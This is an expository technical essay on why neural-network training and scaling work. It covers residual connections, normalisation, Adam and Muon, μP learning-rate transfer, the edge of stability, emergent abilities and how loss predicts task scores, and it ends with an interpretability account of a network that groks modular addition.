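A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the slope of the block is 1 + f′ instead of f′. If f′ is 0.1 in half of 100 blocks and −0.1 in the other half, the gradient at the first block is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of its original size. Without the added input, it would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of its original size. With residual connections, a network with 110 layers did better than one with 20.

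Kaiming He's group doubted that vanishing gradients had caused the original problem, because its networks already used normalisation. Residual connections also help when a block has nothing useful to add, because the block only has to output zero, whereas an ordinary layer has to learn to copy its input.

Normalisation rescales the vector that enters or leaves a layer to a standard size. RMSNorm, a common version, divides every entry by the square root of the average squared entry. It turns both (3, 4) and (300, 400) into (0.85, 1.13), so growth in one layer does not multiply through the next. The original 2017 transformer added each layer's output to the residual stream and then normalised the sum, which rescaled the stream itself. Most later models normalise only the copy of the stream that enters each layer.

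Gundlach and colleagues found that better normalisation reduced the computation needed to reach a given loss by less than a factor of two. However, their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters and about 16 layers, so it was too shallow to show the worst problems with signals passing through many layers. They also note that normalisation improves the reliability of training more than its efficiency.

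### Why Adam works better than plain gradient descent

Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every weight. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its recent gradients and v for their squares, and updates the weight by

w ← w − η m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays about the same from step to step, m/√v is close to 1 or −1 whatever the size of the gradient. Weights with tiny gradients therefore move about as fast as weights with large ones. The standard version, AdamW, adds weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

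Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) argue in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that this matters for language because rare tokens make up much of the text. They trained the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about a tenth of the text. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches, made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on every group.

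A simple model gives each token its own weight and a squared error multiplied by the token's frequency π. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's distance from its correct value by 1 − ηπ. Suppose a common token makes up 10% of the text and a rare one 0.01%. A learning rate of 10 corrects the common token's weight in one step, and training becomes unstable above 20. At a rate of 10, the rare token's distance shrinks by 0.1% per step, so halving it takes about 700 steps. An idealised Adam that takes steps of a fixed size would move both weights equally fast.

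The group tested the explanation by giving image data the same imbalance. It started with a set of handwritten digits that had about 5,000 images in each of ten classes. It then added about 10,000 classes of five images each by copying images and putting barcodes in their corners. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the half of the data from rare classes, while Adam learned from both halves. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD.

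Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that imbalance is the only cause, and they describe imbalanced datasets that gradient descent fits quickly. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reviews other explanations, including large differences in curvature between parts of a transformer and unusually large random errors in its gradients. Random errors can't be the whole explanation, because Kunstner and colleagues saw the same gap when they used all the data at every step.

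Batch size also affects how SGD compares with Adam. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) cites evidence that carefully tuned SGD can perform similarly to Adam with small batches. Gundlach and colleagues found that loss fell with about the same exponent under both optimisers, but that it was nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD and batches of more than 128 sequences. Large runs spread each batch over many chips, so an optimiser that needs small batches is of little use for them even if it reaches the same loss.

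### Keeping the learning rate right as networks grow

The best learning rate usually changes when a network gets wider. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) with image networks between 256 and 8,192 units wide, where the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten. The rate that was best for the narrowest network either gave very bad results on the widest or made training fail. Transformers had the same problem, and wider ones did not always do better than narrower ones.

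A network with one input x, n hidden units and no nonlinearity shows why. Its output is x Σ vᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ are the weights into the hidden units and vᵢ the weights out of them. In the standard setup, each uᵢ starts with variance 1 and each vᵢ with variance 1/n, so the output is about as large as the input. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ and θvᵢ to each uᵢ, where θ depends on the error. The sum Σ vᵢuᵢ then changes by

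θ Σ uᵢ² + θ Σ vᵢ² + a smaller term

The first sum is close to n, so the output changes by about 256θx in the narrowest network and 8,192θx in the widest. Each weight changes only modestly, but the changes add up because they all move the output in the same direction.

Yang and colleagues solve this with maximal update parametrisation, or μP, a set of rules for changing the starting weights and learning rates with width. In this example, μP starts vᵢ with variance 1/n², divides its learning rate by n, and multiplies the learning rate for uᵢ by n. The two sums then contribute about θ each, whatever the width. For Adam, the learning rate of the hidden layers has to fall as 1/n. The transformer version also divides attention scores by the dimension of the query vector instead of its square root.

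With these rules, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant as networks got wider, so an engineer can tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. Yang's group tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published results of the same-size GPT-3 model. The tuning took only 7% as much compute as the large model's training. But GPT-3 may have been a weak baseline, since Wen's group found that its recipe used a poor learning rate at a smaller size.

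μP has limits. Yang and colleagues had a theoretical argument only for transfer across width, and their method did not cover weight decay. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that it works mainly early in training and that engineers have to adjust weight decay to extend the benefit. Depth needs further rules. In *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026), one proposed extension kept the best learning rate roughly constant across depths and another failed. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof of transfer across width came in 2026 and covers only linear networks.

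Engineers can instead fit a formula to the best learning rates of several small models. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the best learning rate for AdamW scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.52. This is close to μP's prediction of −0.5 for networks of fixed depth, whose parameters grow as the square of their width. For the optimiser Muon, the exponent was about −0.42, so a formula fitted to one optimiser would give the wrong rate for the other.

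### The edge of stability

Classical theory sets a limit on the learning rate. Consider a loss of ½Sx², whose curvature is S. Its gradient is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηS)x

The size of x shrinks only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so S must be below 2/η. With S = 20 and a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8, and x bounces from side to side while shrinking towards zero. At 0.11, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and after 20 steps it is 38 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

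The sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction in weight space. Near any setting of the weights, the loss is approximately quadratic, so training should diverge if the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that training can succeed even when the sharpness exceeds this limit, contrary to the natural assumption.

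They trained small networks on images, using all the data at every step. The sharpness rose during training, which they called progressive sharpening, and with a learning rate of 0.01 it reached the predicted limit of 200. The weights then started to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and after about 215 more steps the loss jumped. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over the long run. When they cut the learning rate partway through another run, the sharpness immediately started rising towards the new limit.

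Staying below the limit is possible but slow. In one example, training this way took 3,700 steps, compared with 1,000 at a larger learning rate. In another network, the sharpness rose from 6 to over 2,200 when the steps were too small to restrain it, so staying below the limit would have required a learning rate under 0.001.

Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why training does not diverge, by including one more term in the approximation of the loss. Suppose the weights have moved a distance x from their average position w, along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

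∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The second term produces the oscillation. The third is the gradient of the sharpness, so a step against it also reduces the sharpness. The simplest example is a loss of ½yx², where y is the curvature in the x direction. Each step lowers y by ½ηx², so doubling the oscillation quadruples the reduction in curvature. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the oscillations grow until they push it back below that limit, and then they shrink. Progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again, and the cycle repeats.

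These cycles become chaotic when several directions reach the limit together. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore described only the average path. The oscillation averages to zero, but its square does not. With σ² for the average of x², the path follows

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

When one direction is at the limit, the sharpness stays constant on average, which is possible only if

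σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/|∇S|²

Substituting this value removes the part of the step that would raise the sharpness and leaves the rest unchanged. This central flow closely matched the long-term path of gradient descent in several kinds of network and predicted the size of the oscillations. The group extended it to RMSProp (Adam without momentum). With RMSProp, the oscillations also steer the weights towards flatter regions, where the optimiser can take larger steps.

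The original derivation was informal, and *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a more systematic one. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for how the oscillations grow, and reproduces how the sharpness overshoots the limit and then settles. It is less clear why the sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that it rises only if the level at which it would settle is higher than its starting value.

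Central flows describe training that uses all the data at every step, but language models train on random batches. With random batches, the learning rate and batch size still influence the sharpness, but it does not settle at a fixed value. Engineers therefore can't yet use the theory to predict which learning rates will keep a large language model's training stable.

### Loss spikes and infrastructure

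Large runs sometimes suffer loss spikes, in which the loss suddenly rises and may not recover. Engineers reduce the risk by raising the learning rate gradually at the start and capping the size of the gradient. Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, announced in 2022, had about 20 spikes despite a cap on the gradient. After each spike, its developers went back to a saved copy of the model from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next few hundred batches. Bad data alone did not cause the spikes, because none occurred when the developers trained another, earlier copy on the batches around a spike. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) cites work that links such instabilities to the edge of stability.

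A large run requires infrastructure that can divide the work among many chips. Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10²³ operations. A single chip performing a hundred trillion useful operations a second would have needed more than 180 years. The hardware also affects which training methods look best. Wen and colleagues used 128 chips and batches of at least 400,000 tokens, and found the optimizer Muon faster than Mars, a variant of AdamW. Semenov and colleagues found the reverse with batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, apparently on eight or fewer chips. Wen's group attributes the disagreement largely to batch size.

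### Do better methods change the exponent?

An improvement that lowers only the coefficient saves the same fraction of computation at every scale, while one that increases the exponent saves a larger fraction as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the older LSTMs, after subtracting an estimated floor of 1.9 nats from the loss.

| Network | Compute exponent | Fall in reducible loss with ten times the computation |
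|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19% |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 0.089 | 19% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. One likely reason is that an LSTM stores all its information about the earlier text in a state that it updates at every token. Information from 100 tokens back has to persist through 100 updates, while attention can retrieve it directly. The difference between the two architectures' exponents is evidence that the data alone does not determine the exponent.

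The comparison may be unfair to LSTMs. Their gradients went back through only 32 tokens, and researchers have spent far more effort tuning transformers. The models were tiny, so extrapolating from them is risky. Gundlach's group estimates that better algorithms had made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023, mostly because transformers replaced LSTMs. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves that estimate to anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Some earlier studies found similar exponents across architectures, while one on speech found a larger exponent for transformers.

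The main optimiser comparison is between AdamW and Muon. Muon makes the singular values of each weight matrix's gradient roughly equal, so that weak directions move as fast as strong ones. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, tested simplified versions of several optimisers on a linear model with random features. The exponent for model size was 0.12 for gradient descent, 0.16 for the stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for the stand-in for Muon. But each ran for only 2,000 steps, and gradient descent on a linear model would eventually reach essentially the same solution, so the gap probably reflects unfinished training. The model's features also stay fixed during training, unlike those of a language model.

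Muon seems to change what language models learn. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measured how many directions the feed-forward layers effectively use for rare tokens as they get wider. By one measure, this number grew with an exponent of at least 0.80 under Muon and at most 0.44 under AdamW. For loss, however, the evidence mostly suggests a change in the coefficient rather than the exponent. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), both optimisers had a compute exponent of about 0.05, but Muon reached the same loss with 1.55 times less computation, which is equivalent to about 2% lower loss for the same computation. Because these fits leave out the loss floor, they could hide a modest difference between the exponents.

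Wen and colleagues found that even this advantage shrank, from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. If the trend is real, AdamW has the slightly larger exponent. But Ramani and Jain cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who scaled Muon's settings carefully and found that it kept an advantage of about 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters. A shrinking advantage may therefore mean only that the larger models' settings were further from optimal.

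## From falling loss to new abilities

Larger networks and better optimisers lower the loss, but people want models that can write programs or pass exams. The second claim in "scaling works" is that such abilities come with better prediction. No scaling law for loss implies this, so the claim needs a separate argument and measurements of how task scores change as loss falls.

### Why prediction might require understanding

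The argument has five premises:

1. Text is the product of processes such as calculations, conversations and experiments, and the next token often depends on them.
2. A model reaches the lowest possible loss only if it gives every continuation its true probability in every context.
3. Memorised phrases can't supply these probabilities for new contexts, so a model near the minimum has to compute something equivalent to the process behind the text.
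4. Gradient descent finds such computations at a scale that developers can afford.
5. The model can also use them to answer a question or carry out a task.

Mathematically, cross-entropy is lowest only when a model predicts the true probabilities. For some kinds of text, there is also a strong argument that predicting well requires computation. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for a training set to show each product often. A model that reliably predicts the digits of these products has to calculate them somehow, although only evidence from inside the network can establish how.

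It is much less certain that training gets that far. Only a model at the irreducible loss has to get everything right, and real models have a higher loss. What they haven't learned could be the reasoning people care about, as nostalgebraist feared in 2021.

A common objection is that the average loss mostly reflects frequent, trivial tokens. Suppose one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a multiplication. A model that can predict that a digit comes next, but can't multiply, has a loss of about 2.3 nats on that token. Learning to multiply perfectly would lower the average loss by 0.0000023 nats. By comparison, changing the random starting weights of a model with Chinchilla's loss could change that loss by up to 0.08 nats.

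The objection is correct that average loss does not measure specific skills, since two models with the same average loss could differ completely in arithmetic. It is weaker as a claim about learning, because gradient descent responds to the error on every token, however little that token adds to the average. A model can therefore still learn rare skills, though it may take a long time.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict a language model's later task scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, to try to use information that the average loss hides. Forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve to the average loss, assuming that this one number is enough to predict every task score.

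### Why the curve itself proves little

A clean power law doesn't show that a model is learning anything useful. In the linear models that Maloney and colleagues solved, the scaling law depends on the data only through its covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of variables varies together. If such a model were trained on artificial data with the same covariance as real data but no facts, arguments or grammar, it would improve along the same curve and learn only to predict that data. The curve doesn't show that the model has learned good representations either, because its features can be random.

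The proof covers only simple models, but Barkeshli's transformers are a real example. Their loss followed a power law on random walks, where even a perfect model could learn only which nodes are linked. The usefulness of language models must therefore come from structure in text that the shape of the loss curve does not reveal. The argument from prediction depends on what the text contains, so this result doesn't count against it, but the shape of the curve can't be used to support it.

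### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. The paper collected dozens of cases, including these:

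| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
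| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last case shows that a flat line can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test when given a single example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM, which had the same basic design but was trained with about eight times the computation, later scored above chance.

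The sizes in the table depend on the models' design and training data as well as on the ability. Fine-tuning on instructions helped one family of models only at around 100 billion parameters, but Wei's group notes that other researchers soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design. LLaMA-13B, trained on more and better data, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less computation.

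### The dispute over scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of earning the point is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power, the same arithmetic that LeCun and janus applied to long answers.

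| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 would get all ten tokens of an answer right about once in a thousand attempts. It would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions, so the score would not show its progress.

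Schaeffer's group checked this on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, the same outputs showed smooth improvement as model size increased. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact matches.

The group also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on a hand-labelled list for BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice. This would be weaker evidence that the scoring rules cause the jumps if most of the tasks used those rules anyway. More direct evidence comes from Google's LaMDA models, whose sudden jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. That score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct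 value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others.

The explanation has a limit, which follows from the group's own formula. If the loss per token on a task is (c/N)^α, where c is a constant, the chance of getting n tokens right is

exp(−n(c/N)^α)

This is 10% when n(c/N)^α is 2.3 and 90% when it is 0.105, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 22^(1/α) times as many parameters, however long the answer is. A longer answer moves the rise to larger models but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34, the rise would take nearly 9,000 times as many parameters. It would fit within a factor of ten only if the loss on the task itself fell with an exponent of about 1.3. Strict scoring can hide early progress, but a sharp jump also requires a task on which the loss falls unusually fast.

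Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and called it incomplete. They found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the cross-entropy loss of the right answer fell even in small models whose scores were flat, which supports Schaeffer's group. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise.

### Thresholds that remain

The best evidence that some thresholds are real comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores on 12 tasks against training loss, all three sizes followed the same curve for each task, so a small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one with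 the same loss. Another 28 models, trained from scratch on different amounts of text, gave the same result.

Scores on eight tasks improved from the start, while scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. These four were a collection of Chinese exams, MMLU, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The multiple-choice format alone can't explain the threshold, because scores on a reading test in a similar format improved from the start.

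Du's group then repeated the two exam tests with continuous scores. The probability of the right answer also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score without knowing any of the answers. With four options, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5. If it learns to give each option 25%, its score falls to 0.75. In Du's experiments the Brier score was no better than 0.75 before the threshold. A continuous metric can therefore improve smoothly just because the model's guesses become better calibrated.

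The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer, so it can't be compared with the losses of Chinchilla or GPT-3. The experiment doesn't explain why four different tests have the same threshold. But it does show that accuracy on a task and the probability of the right answer can both show no improvement until the loss reaches the threshold.

Other work has found sudden changes without using task scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same point in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists studies that found similar jumps in the loss on single examples and in internal representations, but leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a new mechanism inside the model.

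Chance can also make an ability look emergent. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small networks trained on addition and tested on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, depending only on the random seed. The ability could therefore seem to improve smoothly with size or to appear suddenly, depending on which seeds were used. Developers usually train only one large model of each size, so they can't tell whether a new ability appeared because the model passed a threshold size or because of a lucky run.

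Another sceptical view is that there are few separate abilities to explain. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attributed the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), memory and knowledge of language. Even if they are right, researchers would still have to explain why in-context learning improves with scale.

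### How well loss predicts task scores

Models trained on the same data to the same loss usually have about the same abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that found this even across different architectures and tokenizers. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues that found substantial differences in task performance between models with nearly identical loss. Du's group suggests that these results conflict because the 2023 study's theory applies to models that are close to the lowest possible loss and were trained further on the task, whereas large language models are far from that point and usually get the task in a prompt.

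Even when models with equal loss have equal ability, predicting a better model's ability requires knowing what score goes with a loss that no model has reached yet. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula. On others, the score was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse as the loss fell.

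The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison between training collections. On a test of conversational questions, one collection looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments rather than the tasks. One test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend across models with similar losses, but showed a trend across models with a wider range of losses.

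Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced a further problem with multiple-choice tests to how they are scored. A model assigns a probability to the right answer among all possible continuations, and scoring then compares that probability with those of a few specific wrong answers. Suppose that in a larger model the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 3%, but the probability of one wrong answer rises from 0.5% to 4%. The larger model is three times as likely to produce the right answer, but its score on the question falls from one to zero because the wrong answer is now more probable.

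The group measured how closely each question's score followed training computation. On a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer, but for only 40% when the score compared that probability with those of the other options. The Brier score removes the sharp cut-off between right and wrong, but it didn't restore the correlation because it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

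Losses on several kinds of text can predict benchmark scores better than a single loss. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) used a formula based on several such losses to fit scores on 14 popular benchmarks with low error. Forecasts from very small models also depend on careful tuning. When Lourie and Cho's group tried four training settings at each size for models with 4 to 34 million parameters, no scaling law was visible even for loss. They needed 256 settings to get an accurate one. Forecasting task scores from badly tuned small models adds further errors to those in the loss forecast.

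### Forecasting from scores near zero

The hardest case is a test on which every affordable model scores close to zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with this by giving the models help. They might show a model a worked solution with some of the words hidden, or only the first part of the solution. They then vary the amount of help, H, and fit one formula to all the scores. Apart from a floor and a ceiling, it is

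score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of the training computation and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Help and computation add up inside the same function, so a small model with a hint gives information about a larger model without one. To forecast the larger model's score, the researchers set H to zero.

They tested this on GSM8K with Delphi, an open series of models that have had only pretraining. Without help, every Delphi model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%. When shown the solution with half its words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. The most accurate forecasts used another kind of help, in which a stronger model that is shown the solution influences the choice of each token. The formula, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, predicted the score of a model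 trained with a thousand times as much computation to within 3 percentage points. The actual score was 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across GSM8K, a mathematics competition and a set of very hard expert questions, forecasting from aided scores reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

These results weaken the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable in principle, since a score near zero can hide steady progress that a hint makes measurable. But the forecasts were for models that already existed, and the main comparison left out families in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero. The baseline was a simple curve, which has little information to fit when scores are near zero. For one family, it predicted a score close to 100% when the true value was 12%. The GSM8K forecasts also relied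 on averaging several training runs at each model size. With one run per size, the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method needs a worked solution for every problem, so it can't yet forecast abilities that nobody has thought to test.

### Why rising benchmarks don't test the scaling law

Leading models have kept improving at a steady rate. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single Capabilities Index by estimating how difficult each test is and how capable each model is. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By Epoch's estimates, it has grown by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

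This trend does not test pretraining scaling laws, because the index measures task scores over calendar time, while a scaling law relates loss to model size, data and computation. Developers have also changed much more than the scale of pretraining. For example, they have improved their data, and *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained with the same amount of computation can get different task scores if their pretraining data differ.

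Progress also comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, as DeepSeek did with R1. It can raise scores in mathematics and programming without lowering the loss on ordinary text.

Developers can also use more computation when the model answers. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and a program can check each answer. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, although the model's weights have not changed. Letting a model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers also uses more computation. Reinforcement learning can train the model to use that computation well, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the training and how much from the extra computation.

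Nobody outside the companies can work out how much each factor contributed. There seem to be no published estimates of training computation for the leading closed models of 2026. The index would look the same whether pretraining is still helping as much as before or its benefits have shrunk and reinforcement learning has made up the difference.

Open models provide better evidence that pretraining itself produces abilities. Du's group kept the data and architecture fixed, used no reinforcement learning, and still saw scores rise as the loss fell. Larger pretraining runs alone raised the Delphi models' scores on GSM8K from about 2% to 25.9%. The largest Delphi model used about a sixth of the computation used to train Chinchilla in 2022, so these results don't establish how much another tenfold increase in computation would improve today's best models.

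## What it takes to explain a trained network

Two networks can have the same loss and test scores but work out their answers differently, so these measurements are not enough to identify the algorithms that training produced. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for those algorithms inside the network. Their most complete explanations are of very small systems, such as a network that adds numbers and a circuit that continues repeated text.

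If interpretability is to explain why scaling works, it has to answer five questions:

1. What did the model learn?
2. In what form does it store this in its weights and activations?
3. How does it compute an answer from what it has stored?
4. Why did training find this solution instead of memorising the training data?
5. What does a larger model have that a smaller one lacks?

Simon and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have mostly described finished mechanisms and have focused less on how they form. Comparisons between models of different sizes matter most for explaining scaling, because even a complete account of one network would not explain why a larger one does better.

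### Evidence about what a network computes

The weakest kind of evidence is a correlation. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the property. But the network may never use that information, and a powerful probe can compute the property from activations that only preserve the words.

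Ablation tests whether part of a network has a causal effect. Researchers switch the part off, usually by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs, and measure what gets worse. An important part can look useless if another part compensates for its loss. Setting an output to zero can also make an unimportant part look essential, because later layers never receive a zero from it in normal use. This is one reason to use the average instead.

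Activation patching is more specific. Researchers run the network on two inputs and copy one activation from the first run into the second. If copying an activation from "The capital of France is" into "The capital of Italy is" changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation carries information about the country. However, patching only detects what differs between the two inputs. Both inputs here are about capitals, so patching would reveal nothing about how the network recognises that topic.

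Researchers can also test whether a proposed algorithm is sufficient by substituting it for the network's own components and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. Matching the network's answers isn't enough to show that the network uses the algorithm, because different algorithms can give the same answers.

Finally, researchers can use an explanation to predict something nobody has observed yet, such as the effect of changing the architecture. A correct prediction is better evidence than a fit to results already known, but a rival explanation may predict the same result.

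### A network that learns to add

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours instead of 12, 100 + 50 is 37. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small artificial tasks of this kind. They found that a network's accuracy on unseen examples could rise from chance to perfect long after it had fitted its training examples. They called this late improvement grokking. Networks with fewer training examples had to train for longer before it happened.

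Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. The network was a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised the training pairs, which it could do easily because it had about 60 weights for each one. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%.

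The finished network turns addition into rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, and it stores this angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and feed-forward parts then add the angles of the two numbers using standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

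For every possible answer c, the output layer computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. For k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is one short of 113. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, while the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6.

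Nanda's group tested this account in several ways. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Since the formula did better than the network, it can't be an exact copy. It explains how the network gets the right answers but leaves out some of what the network computes.

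A probe alone would not have been enough to explain the network, because the embedding matrix contains a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly use. A probe would have found that frequency, and a researcher could easily have mistaken it for part of the algorithm.

### Gradual change beneath a sudden rise

Once Nanda's group knew the five frequencies, they measured how much of the algorithm was present in copies of the network saved during training. They used two progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the parts that belong to the five frequencies, so it falls as the algorithm takes shape. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those parts are removed, and it stays low as long as memorization is enough to get those pairs right.

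| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The adding circuit formed gradually, over thousands of passes in which the test loss hardly changed. The test loss then fell suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Weight decay favours the adding circuit because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok.

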